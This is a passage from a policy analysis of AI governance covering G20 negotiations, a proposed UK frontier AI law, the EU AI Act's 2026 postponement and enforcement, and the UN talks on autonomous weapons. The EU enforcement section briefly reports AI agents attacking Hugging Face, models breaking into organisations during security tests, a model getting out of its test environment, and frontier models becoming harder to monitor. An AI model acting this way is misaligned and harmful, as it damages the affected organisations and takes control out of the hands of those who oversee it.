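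The G20 works by consensus, which in principle gives every member a veto, though the others can sometimes work around it. The United States boycotted the November 2025 summit in Johannesburg and objected to a joint declaration, but most of the other members adopted one anyway. An AI agreement adopted without the United States would be a poor outcome, because most of the leading developers are American and only the US government has direct authority over them.

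President Trump has given little reason for optimism. In September 2026 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as the Associated Press (2026) reported. He will still be in office during the Manchester summit. Burnham may be able to offer him something more practical than a statement of principle, since the two countries announced a partnership in September on using AI to protect critical infrastructure. The Trump administration might also accept transparency and incident reporting if Congress had already passed a law requiring both.

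The G20's record on AI suggests what its members can agree on. In 2019 they adopted non-binding AI principles based on those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that those on AI never used the language of rivalry or a race. Turobov interprets this as evidence of real cooperation. Such language may also be absent because every government must accept every sentence, so a rival's objection would remove it. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had already called for a compact at Johannesburg, with principles including human oversight, safety by design and transparency, according to Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*.

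### Agreement abroad or a law at home first

The case for starting abroad is strongest for rules that would stop companies from building something. If Britain alone banned automated AI research, Google DeepMind could move that work to California, and people in Britain would be in about as much danger as before. Browne (2026), a former defence secretary, argues that Britain cannot solve the problem of superintelligence alone, and that every government should in principle be able to support a prohibition because none would benefit from a technology that nobody can control. His argument assumes that governments agree about the danger. A government that expects to control superintelligence, or doubts that it is possible, may see an advantage in developing more advanced AI first.

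Ministers also have reason to worry about retaliation. Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules burden American companies, and a British law on frontier models would apply mostly to American companies. An agreement that the United States had signed would remove that problem.

These arguments are much weaker against the powers that both committees want testers to have. Britain can require any company that offers a model there to let officials examine it, wherever the company trained it, so moving researchers abroad would not avoid the duty. Large developers have also accepted comparable duties in American states, and some asked for them.

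Testers might need such powers soon. Mondaq reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release, and the institute could do nothing because the system is voluntary. A law would make the company choose between allowing the test and keeping the model out of Britain. The most serious practical objection to acting alone is that some companies might stay out, since Britain's market is smaller than that of the United States or the European Union. Parliament could reduce this risk by first requiring only access for testers and incident reports, which would cost a developer little compared with the revenue it would lose by staying out.

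A domestic law would also help Burnham negotiate, because he is asking other governments to let independent experts check developers when British experts still need the developers' permission to do so. Britain has expertise to offer, since AISI's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press. A working law would let other governments see what the tests require, what they cost and whether companies leave the country. The business committee asked ministers to publish their G20 objectives within three months and assess the options for a treaty, but insisted that international talks must not delay safeguards at home.

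Parliament would still have to pass a law if Britain started abroad, because a G20 declaration cannot give AISI any powers. The data bill that got caught up in the copyright dispute took about eight months to pass, and the Online Safety Act, a larger and more contested law, took about 19. If ministers introduced a frontier AI bill in December 2027, just after the Manchester summit, and it took a similar time, it would pass between August 2028 and July 2029, at least four years after the King's Speech of 2024. Britain must hold a general election by August 2029, and any bill that has not passed when Parliament dissolves is lost.

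Burnham acknowledged on 30 November that the world cannot wait for the summit before acting. The bill and the G20 agreement do not compete for the same parliamentary time, so the government could legislate for testing and incident reports now. It could leave any ban on building superintelligence to the negotiations, because a ban by the UK alone would achieve little.

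## The European Union: binding rules adopted, then postponed

The European Union has already done through binding law what Burnham hopes the G20 will do by declaration. Its 27 member states share one law, the AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies to any company that offers AI in the EU. (The Council of Europe, which has its own AI convention, is a separate organisation.) In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's largest set of duties days before they were due to begin.

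Binding rules of this kind are still rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared the EU with 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only the EU legally required AI model developers to evaluate their models.

### Why governments and campaigners go to Brussels

Governments went to the EU first, not after their own parliaments had rejected AI laws. They did so mainly to protect the single market, in which a product that is legal in one member state can generally be sold in the rest. Twenty-seven different AI laws would have made that difficult. The EU's market of about 450 million people also gives it more influence over American developers than any one member state has, and companies may follow its rules elsewhere (the Brussels effect). For campaigners, one success in Brussels covers countries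 whose governments would never have introduced such a law. Industry lobbyists have the same incentive, since an exemption won there also applies across the EU.

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly, without national legislation. According to its opening recital, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act allows it. In the American terms used earlier, the Act is mostly a ceiling. Member states can still adopt stricter rules on police use of facial recognition and stronger protections for workers, and the Act does not cover military or national security uses. Italy's 2025 AI law made harmful deepfakes a crime but stated that it added no obligations to those in the Act.

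Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A national government that wanted tougher testing of these models would probably have to seek it through the EU.

### Where an EU law can stop

The Commission has the sole right to propose most EU laws. Parliament and national governments can only ask it to propose one, so it has much the same control over the agenda as British ministers. Ursula von der Leyen promised in July 2019 to propose AI legislation within 100 days of becoming Commission president. The proposal came on 21 April 2021, almost 17 months after she took office.

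In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive meant to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI, because it saw no prospect of agreement.

A proposal then needs the approval of both the European Parliament, which normally decides by a majority of votes cast, and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit. The Council needs a qualified majority, meaning at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27) that together represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Governments representing more than 35% of the population can block a law, but only if there are at least four of them. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

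Parliament and the Council must approve identical texts. To avoid sending drafts back and forth, their negotiators do much of the bargaining in private talks with the Commission, called trilogues, and both institutions usually approve the result unchanged. No single government has a veto, whereas each G20 member in principle does.

### France, Germany and Italy in late 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its use and contained no duties for general-purpose models. Interest in such duties grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In June 2023 Parliament voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a text that covered all "foundation models". Their developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, involve independent experts, and register their models in an EU database.

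In November, weeks before the last planned trilogue, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on models. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI and to have model developers follow codes of conduct, which at first would carry no penalties. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two of Europe's few developers of large models, had lobbied against the rules.

Together the three countries had about 47% of the EU's population, well over the 35% needed to block the law, but blocking it also required a fourth country, which could be as small as Malta, with about 0.1% of the population. Without a fourth, the law would have passed if the other 24 governments had all voted in favour. But those governments were reluctant to outvote three of the EU's largest members.

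Parliament could also veto the law, and its negotiators refused to accept one without binding rules on models. Both sides were short of time because Parliament would soon break up for the June 2024 elections. They reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after three days of talks.

The final text requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" have safety duties. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice.

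The three governments lost on their main demand, since the duties are binding and the Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code of practice comes closest to what they had asked for. They were not solely responsible for confining the safety duties to the largest models, because Spain, which then chaired the Council, had already suggested separate tiers in October. Compared with Parliament's text, the deal covers far fewer models but requires more for the largest ones, notably on incident reports and security.

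France kept its reservations until early February 2024, when the ambassadors of all 27 states endorsed the text. Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed on 21 May. Adoption took 37 months.

### Late standards and calls for a pause

The Act was always due to take effect in stages. Bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025, duties on general-purpose models from August 2025, and most other rules from August 2026. The August 2026 rules included duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and toys, were due to apply from August 2027.

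The high-risk duties are general. For example, a system must be accurate and robust, and people must be able to oversee it. The Commission left the technical detail to CEN and CENELEC, two private European organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Once the EU formally recognises one of their standards, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the law.

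The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but the two organisations missed that date. In October 2025 they shortened their procedures in the hope of publishing the main standards by the end of 2026, still months after the high-risk duties were due to begin in August. Standards committees are also a venue for shaping the rules, and they favour companies because the work takes years of unpaid technical drafting that few campaign groups can afford. The delay also gave opponents of the August 2026 date their best argument, whether or not anyone intended it.

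In July 2025, more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be "no grace period" and "no pause". On 19 November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital laws.

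The late standards and the complaints of European industry probably explain the Commission's choice of which rules to postpone better than American pressure does. The Trump administration was also pressing the EU. Vice President JD Vance had warned European leaders against excessive AI regulation in February 2025, and TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions reports of American objections and of lobbying by large US and European technology firms. But the high-risk rules that the Commission wanted to postpone affect a great many European manufacturers, banks and employers. It left in place the rules on general-purpose models, which mostly affect American developers.

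### What the EU adopted in 2026

The Commission proposed that the duties begin six months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, or twelve months after for AI in regulated products (Borg Bugeja, 2026, *Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal*). They would have started by December 2027 and August 2028 respectively at the latest. If the Commission had confirmed this in December 2026, for example, an employer's recruitment software would have had to comply from June 2027.

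Parliament replaced this trigger with fixed dates, which gave companies certainty but ruled out an earlier start. Two of its committees backed the change by 101 votes to 9 on 18 March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. The full Parliament adopted the position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to its press release. Its negotiators reached a deal with the Council on 7 May.

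In its final vote on 16 June, Parliament approved the package by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* shows that 135 of the abstentions came from three groups on the right and 31 of the votes against came from the Left group. Most Socialists and Greens voted in favour. They may have found this easier because the package also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

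The Council adopted the law on 29 June at a meeting of employment and health ministers in Luxembourg, as Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records. Any group of ministers can adopt a text that the ambassadors have already settled. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these dates:

| Rules | Start date in the 2024 Act | Start date now |
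|---|---|---|
| First bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025; fines a year later | Unchanged |
| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but existing systems had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| Ban on AI for sexual images without consent and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
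| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

How long the rules take to bind companies therefore depends on the duty. Rules on general-purpose models began to apply 51 months after the Commission's 2021 proposal, but only 26 months after Parliament first voted for such rules. The main duties for high-risk systems will apply 79 months after the proposal, up from 63 before the postponement.

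The postponement took just over seven months from proposal to adoption, about a fifth of the time the Act had needed. Both went through the same three institutions, so the number of veto points cannot explain the difference. In Tsebelis's theory, the distance between the players' positions also matters, and in 2026 the Commission, the Council and most of Parliament wanted much the same thing.

### Was the postponement justified?

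The case for the delay is that companies cannot be expected to meet technical duties before anyone has settled what those duties mean in practice. A company that guessed wrong might have to redesign its product once the standards appeared. The amending regulation cites the late standards and guidance, and the late appointment of national enforcement authorities. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the delay was "not about backing down from the rules", TRT World reported. Joerg Heidrich, a German IT lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, considered the August 2026 date practically impossible to meet.

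However, the standards are voluntary, and companies can show compliance in other ways, though at greater cost and with less certainty. Some of the postponed duties also have little to do with standards. An employer needs no technical standard to tell applicants that software is helping to decide who gets the job, but the amendments postponed that duty too.

Some products will also remain exempt after the delay ends. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin don't have to comply until their design changes significantly. According to the regulation's recitals, a company that has sold even one unit by then can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. The exemption is limited because most software changes often, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Still, the delay gives companies 16 more months to release exempt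 systems.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) makes the opposite objection, that the Act regulates high-risk systems too heavily and that the omnibus delayed the rules without fixing this. Her objection suggests a reason to expect another attempt to change the rules before December 2027, since companies that disliked the duties themselves still have to prepare for them. In Colorado, a delay of the state's AI Act gave its opponents another legislative session, in which they replaced it.

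A shorter postponement, limited to the duties that depend on standards, would have been easier to defend. The regulation requires the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time but sets no penalty for missing the date again. The postponement has little direct effect on catastrophic risk, because the high-risk rules mostly protect people from faulty or discriminatory decisions and unsafe products. The Act's safety rules for frontier developers are in the chapter on general-purpose models.

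### Enforcing the rules on general-purpose models

These rules had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code of practice. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign, but the duties bind them too.

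The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can therefore examine a frontier model without the developer's consent, which Britain's AISI cannot do. However, Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit has only 36 staff.

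The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

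Agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face that summer, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during security tests. Commission officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. The companies also handed over documents voluntarily. In October, Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

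Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the office would not apply the rules during testing. But if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case, the Act would apply.

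That is a sensible policy, since a company could otherwise lose control of an unreleased model without having to answer to the AI Office. It is less clear that the law supports it. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which supports the Commission's reading, but the Act's definition of such testing describes planned trials, not escapes. A fined company could take the question to the EU's Court of Justice. California's SB 53 had a similar gap, and the state ended up suing OpenAI under older laws.

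The Commission also has to consider how Washington would react. Soares reported that after the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Schwab and colleagues summarise the researcher Anton Leicht's argument that repeated delays have weakened the Act and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. The delays did not affect the rules for those developers, so his first point applies mainly to high-risk systems. His second point is harder to dismiss while the Commission has asked questions but not yet imposed a penalty.

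Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Almost four months in, the office was sending further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, reports that the office asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. An open letter from three other advocacy groups urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. The groups also wanted the EU to become able to check what developers tell it, because the strictest duties still rely on the companies' own declarations.

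## Autonomous weapons: between a Geneva convention and the UN General Assembly

The EU's AI Act excludes military uses of AI. Governments negotiate over the most contested of these, weapons that pick their own targets, at talks in Geneva where any one state can block a decision. Supporters of a treaty have therefore also gone to the UN General Assembly in New York, which decides by vote. In November 2026, thirteen years after first agreeing to hold talks, governments promised to write some kind of agreement by 2028 but could not settle whether it would be binding.

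An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving the strike. Once someone activates it, it fires at whatever its sensors match to a target profile, such as the heat or radar signature of a tank. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A drone whose pilot chooses each target by remote control is not autonomous. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

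The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. Governments disagree about whether to add bans and limits specific to these weapons.

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as those on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A new protocol binds only the parties that accept it, but the parties adopt protocols by consensus, so one state can block a protocol even if it could have declined to be bound by it.

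### From informal meetings to a draft

In 2013, the CCW's parties agreed to hold informal expert talks on autonomous weapons without committing to write any rules, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then created a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them, which agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles in 2019.

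At the CCW's review conference in December 2021, a majority wanted to open negotiations on binding rules. Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing this, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). A US proposal to spend two years on a voluntary code of conduct attracted little support. The conference settled on ten days of meetings in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures.

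In 2023, the parties gave the expert group a more specific task. It had until 2026 to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a voluntary declaration, so governments that disagreed about the goal could work on the same draft. The group met for 30 days over three years under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who kept revising what he called a rolling text.

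Much of the work concerned single words. An earlier version of the rolling text described an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage" a target without human intervention. States argued at length in September 2025 over whether to add "identify", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* of December 2025 includes the word. Each added function can narrow the definition, because the rules then cover only weapons that also perform that function without human intervention.

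Support for a treaty grew during these talks. At the September 2025 session, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. The number passed 70 during the March 2026 session, after a group of African states joined, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. It reached 76 in September 2026. Seventy of these states were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Because the CCW decides by consensus, a single state could still block negotiations.

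### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group's last session was due to end on Friday 4 September. That evening In den Bosch "stopped the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and the group adopted its report in the early hours of Saturday.

The report contains the first definition of these weapons that all the parties have accepted. According to a UN transcript, In den Bosch told the group that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also said that it covers a weapon told to find and attack any tank in an area, because the weapon chooses the targets, whereas soldiers who send a weapon against a particular enemy formation have chosen the targets themselves.

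The report also affirms that using these weapons requires human control and judgement, and that nobody can transfer responsibility for an attack to a machine. But the group removed or weakened much of the content of earlier drafts.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the weapons | Included | Included |
| Human control and judgement | Required, with detailed measures | Required, with fewer measures |
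| Predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable systems | Required | Removed |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Specific ban | No specific ban |
| Use only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks | Included until the 2026 revisions | Absent |
| New legal review after a system is modified | Included | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Mentioned | Removed |
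| Design and development | Covered | References removed |

Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on the cuts. The Insider's *США и Россия исключили из проекта правил для ИИ-оружия обязательную проверку цели*, which relays a Washington Post investigation, reports that the two delegations pressed for changes for about 15 hours on the last day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and sent out observers from campaign groups. Each had brought about ten lawyers, almost twice as many as other delegations. It also reports that they got negotiators to drop a requirement that a person check AI-selected targets before a strike.

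That requirement would have changed military practice more than anything left in the report. A weapon that waits for someone to check each target does not strike autonomously, so the rule would have come close to banning the weapons' defining feature. The requirements on predictability and reliability would have allowed autonomous strikes but obliged armies to test the weapons for both qualities.

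The consensus rule itself caused some deletions. The day before the report's adoption, In den Bosch explained why he had dropped one paragraph, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened obligations that states already had. He could find no third word, so he removed the paragraph and left its subject to future negotiations.

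Governments also disagreed about what they had accepted. Turkey said before the adoption that the report created no new obligations and should not become the basis for a binding agreement. Brazil regretted the cuts but called what remained a firm foundation for negotiating such an agreement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, considered the report a missed opportunity but enough to begin with. Before the session, the ICRC had asked in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but the report does not contain one.

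### The votes in New York

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. Resolutions on weapons go first to its disarmament committee, the First Committee, and then to the full Assembly. Supporters of a treaty brought their first resolution on autonomous weapons there in 2023, ten years after the Geneva process began.

| Date | Votes for, against and abstaining | Main effect |
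|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152–4–11 | Asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report |
| 2 December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Created consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 1 December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Called on the CCW to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiations" |
| October 2026 (First Committee) | 163 in favour | Called for states to negotiate an instrument |

Russia objected from the start. It told the First Committee in 2023 that the resolution was meant to undermine the work of the CCW and its expert group, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia, Belarus, India, Mali and Niger voted against it there, and China and Israel were among the eight that abstained. Russia can block a decision by itself in the CCW but needs about half the votes to do so in the General Assembly. Its preference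 for the CCW fits Schattschneider's argument that the side content with the present situation tries to keep a conflict small.

The majority has still not used its votes to open treaty negotiations. The 2024 resolution did not open them because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed the idea, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The sponsors could have outvoted these states, but they wanted a large majority and hoped to keep the main military powers involved, so they accepted "open informal consultations".

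Officials from 96 countries attended these consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025. The CCW deals with armed conflict and mostly leaves aside subjects such as human rights, ethics and police use of the weapons, but officials could discuss them here. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), most of the states calling for a treaty wanted to ban unpredictable systems. That December, the Assembly referred the matter back to the CCW. By then, the Assembly served mainly to put pressure on the Geneva talks, much as foreign governments put pressure on a state in Keck and Sikkink's boomerang model.

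General Assembly resolutions on weapons are recommendations, so a state that voted for all four can still build and use autonomous weapons. The Assembly can bind the UN itself, for example by ordering a report or paying for a meeting. It can also convene a conference to draft a treaty, or adopt a finished treaty by vote, but the treaty will bind only the states that join.

The Assembly did this for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at a UN conference that worked by consensus. The treaty's supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The change of venue was quick because negotiators had already finished the text. There is no finished treaty text on autonomous weapons to take to the Assembly.

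Large majorities can also hide the opposition of the states that matter most. On the day of the 2025 vote, the Assembly also voted 118 to 9 to demand human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, but nuclear-armed France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the nine against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. A milder resolution, which arranged informal exchanges on military AI in general, received 167 votes, and Russia, the United States and Israel were among the five states that opposed it.

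### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president had called for a completed treaty by 2026. In den Bosch had said in March that this deadline would realistically be missed, ThePrint reported. Supporters hoped for at least a decision to begin negotiating. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots coalition asked for a one-year mandate.

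Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement. Around 100 countries fairly quickly supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press, which cites Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, though their positions differed.

Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda. Its delegate had told a preparatory meeting in September that existing law was sufficient and that each state should decide how to exercise human control, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war.

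The United States was willing to accept written guidelines but not binding rules. KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that it proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines. In September it had praised the experts' definition and asked for more time to study how existing law applies, with states voluntarily sharing their practices. At the same meeting, Israel had stressed that the experts' report did not settle what form an agreement would take.

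The dispute then narrowed to the verb in the mandate. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations would not accept "negotiate". The parties agreed on "elaborate", which Yeni Şafak, drawing on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports as "develop". They announced the compromise at 4:30 on Saturday morning. The expert group has two years to produce an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

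The choice of verb matters less than the decision to postpone the question of the instrument's legal form. In 2019, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. The CCW parties had also used the word in 2021, but only about "possible measures", and they have now agreed that there will be an instrument. The decision on its legal form will also require consensus, so in 2028 Russia or the United States can again refuse a binding protocol.

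The resulting timeline was two years, closer to the one year campaigners wanted than to Washington's five. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement was "still open", according to Anews. She was disappointed that arguments over procedure had kept the conference from reviewing how well states follow the convention's existing rules.

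The ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and urged governments to act on the call by 163 states in New York. Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that states had decided it was enough to talk about the issue "for the 14th year".

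Tegmark's complaint about the pace is fair, but he understates how much has changed since 2021, when the same parties could not even agree that there should be an instrument. Nakamitsu's description is generous, because a non-binding restatement of existing law would fulfil the mandate.

### How landmines and cluster munitions left the CCW

Treaty supporters have twice given up on the CCW and negotiated elsewhere, and campaigners often cite both cases. In May 1996, the CCW's parties tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person comes near or touches them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a complete ban. They negotiated outside the UN, and states opposed to a ban could not block the text.

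Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In November 2006, a CCW review conference did not agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, and Norway announced a separate process.

| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the separate process | October 1996 | November 2006 |
| Governments agreed the text | September 1997, after 11 months | May 2008, after 18 months |
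| Signing began | December 1997, after 14 months | December 2008, after about 2 years |
| Treaty took effect | March 1999, after 29 months | August 2010, after almost 4 years |
| Major military powers outside | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, South Korea | The same seven, and others including Brazil, Turkey and Ukraine |

Each process produced a text within eighteen months because it included mainly governments that already wanted a ban. In Tsebelis's terms, the organisers removed the veto players with the most distant views. A government can lead on one weapon and stay out of a ban on another. Brazil, one of the seven sponsors in November 2026, has produced cluster munitions and never joined the ban on them.

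The mine ban seems to have influenced some states that did not join. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, but only about a dozen still did twenty years later, and legal trade almost stopped. The United States kept its right to use mines but hardly used any after 1991. It is hard to say how much of this the treaty caused, because the United States had restricted exports in 1992, before the ban existed, and fought few wars in which mines would have helped.

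The evidence on cluster munitions is similar but weaker. The last American manufacturer, Textron, stopped making them in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate, although the United States had not signed the treaty. But in 2023 the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine. Russia has used both kinds of weapon extensively in Ukraine, so neither ban restrained it in a major war.

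Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the mine treaty in 2025 and early 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. Lithuania had already left the ban on cluster munitions. A ban without the main military powers is vulnerable to such withdrawals, because members that border a non-member can come to see the ban as a disadvantage.

### A strict treaty for some or a weaker text for all

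At the September meeting, Singapore argued against leaving Geneva. It shares the hope for binding rules but thinks a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most capable of building and using these weapons. Some governments that want a treaty also support staying. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate and, in the same speech, warned against moving the talks elsewhere because separate forums might deepen the divisions between states.

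The weapons themselves make the precedents less encouraging. An inspector can recognise a landmine, but a software update may let a drone that needed a pilot's approval attack by itself. Rich armies could also give up mines without losing much, whereas many now regard autonomy as essential to their plans.

A strict treaty could do some good even without the main powers. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told KPBS that, unlike nuclear weapons, some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build, including for criminals and armed groups. Members could make such weapons harder to get by banning production and sale on their own territory and prosecuting violators. A narrow ban would also be easier to check than a general duty of human control. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people covers those "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons",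 wording that closely follows the mine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine.

The choice between a strict treaty that only some states join and a weaker text that every state accepts depends on how much each would reduce autonomous attacks. To use invented numbers, suppose the strict treaty's members would otherwise account for 10% of the world's autonomous attacks and give them up completely, and disapproval leads the states outside to make 5% fewer. Attacks then fall by 10% plus 5% of the remaining 90%, or 14.5% in all, and the weaker text would have to reduce them by more than that to do better. A text that merely restates existing law would probably reduce attacks very little, since Russia and the United States already say they follow that law. But if the text required a person to check each target, and the main powers obeyed it, it would easily reduce attacks by more than the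 strict treaty.

The value of keeping the main powers in the talks therefore depends on what they will accept. In September, they rejected requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable, which most other governments considered a minimum. Unless they change their minds by 2028, a CCW text is likely to be worth less than a strict treaty among willing states.

Governments can pursue both a CCW protocol and a separate treaty. The 1996 CCW protocol on mines binds the United States, Russia, China and India, among others, and a stricter mine treaty followed a year later. But the order of the two agreements matters. In 2011, after the ban on cluster munitions had taken effect, the United States and others proposed a weaker CCW protocol to cover countries outside the ban. About 50 states, many of them members of the ban, opposed the protocol because it would have permitted weapons the ban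 outlawed. They were able to block it because CCW decisions require consensus.

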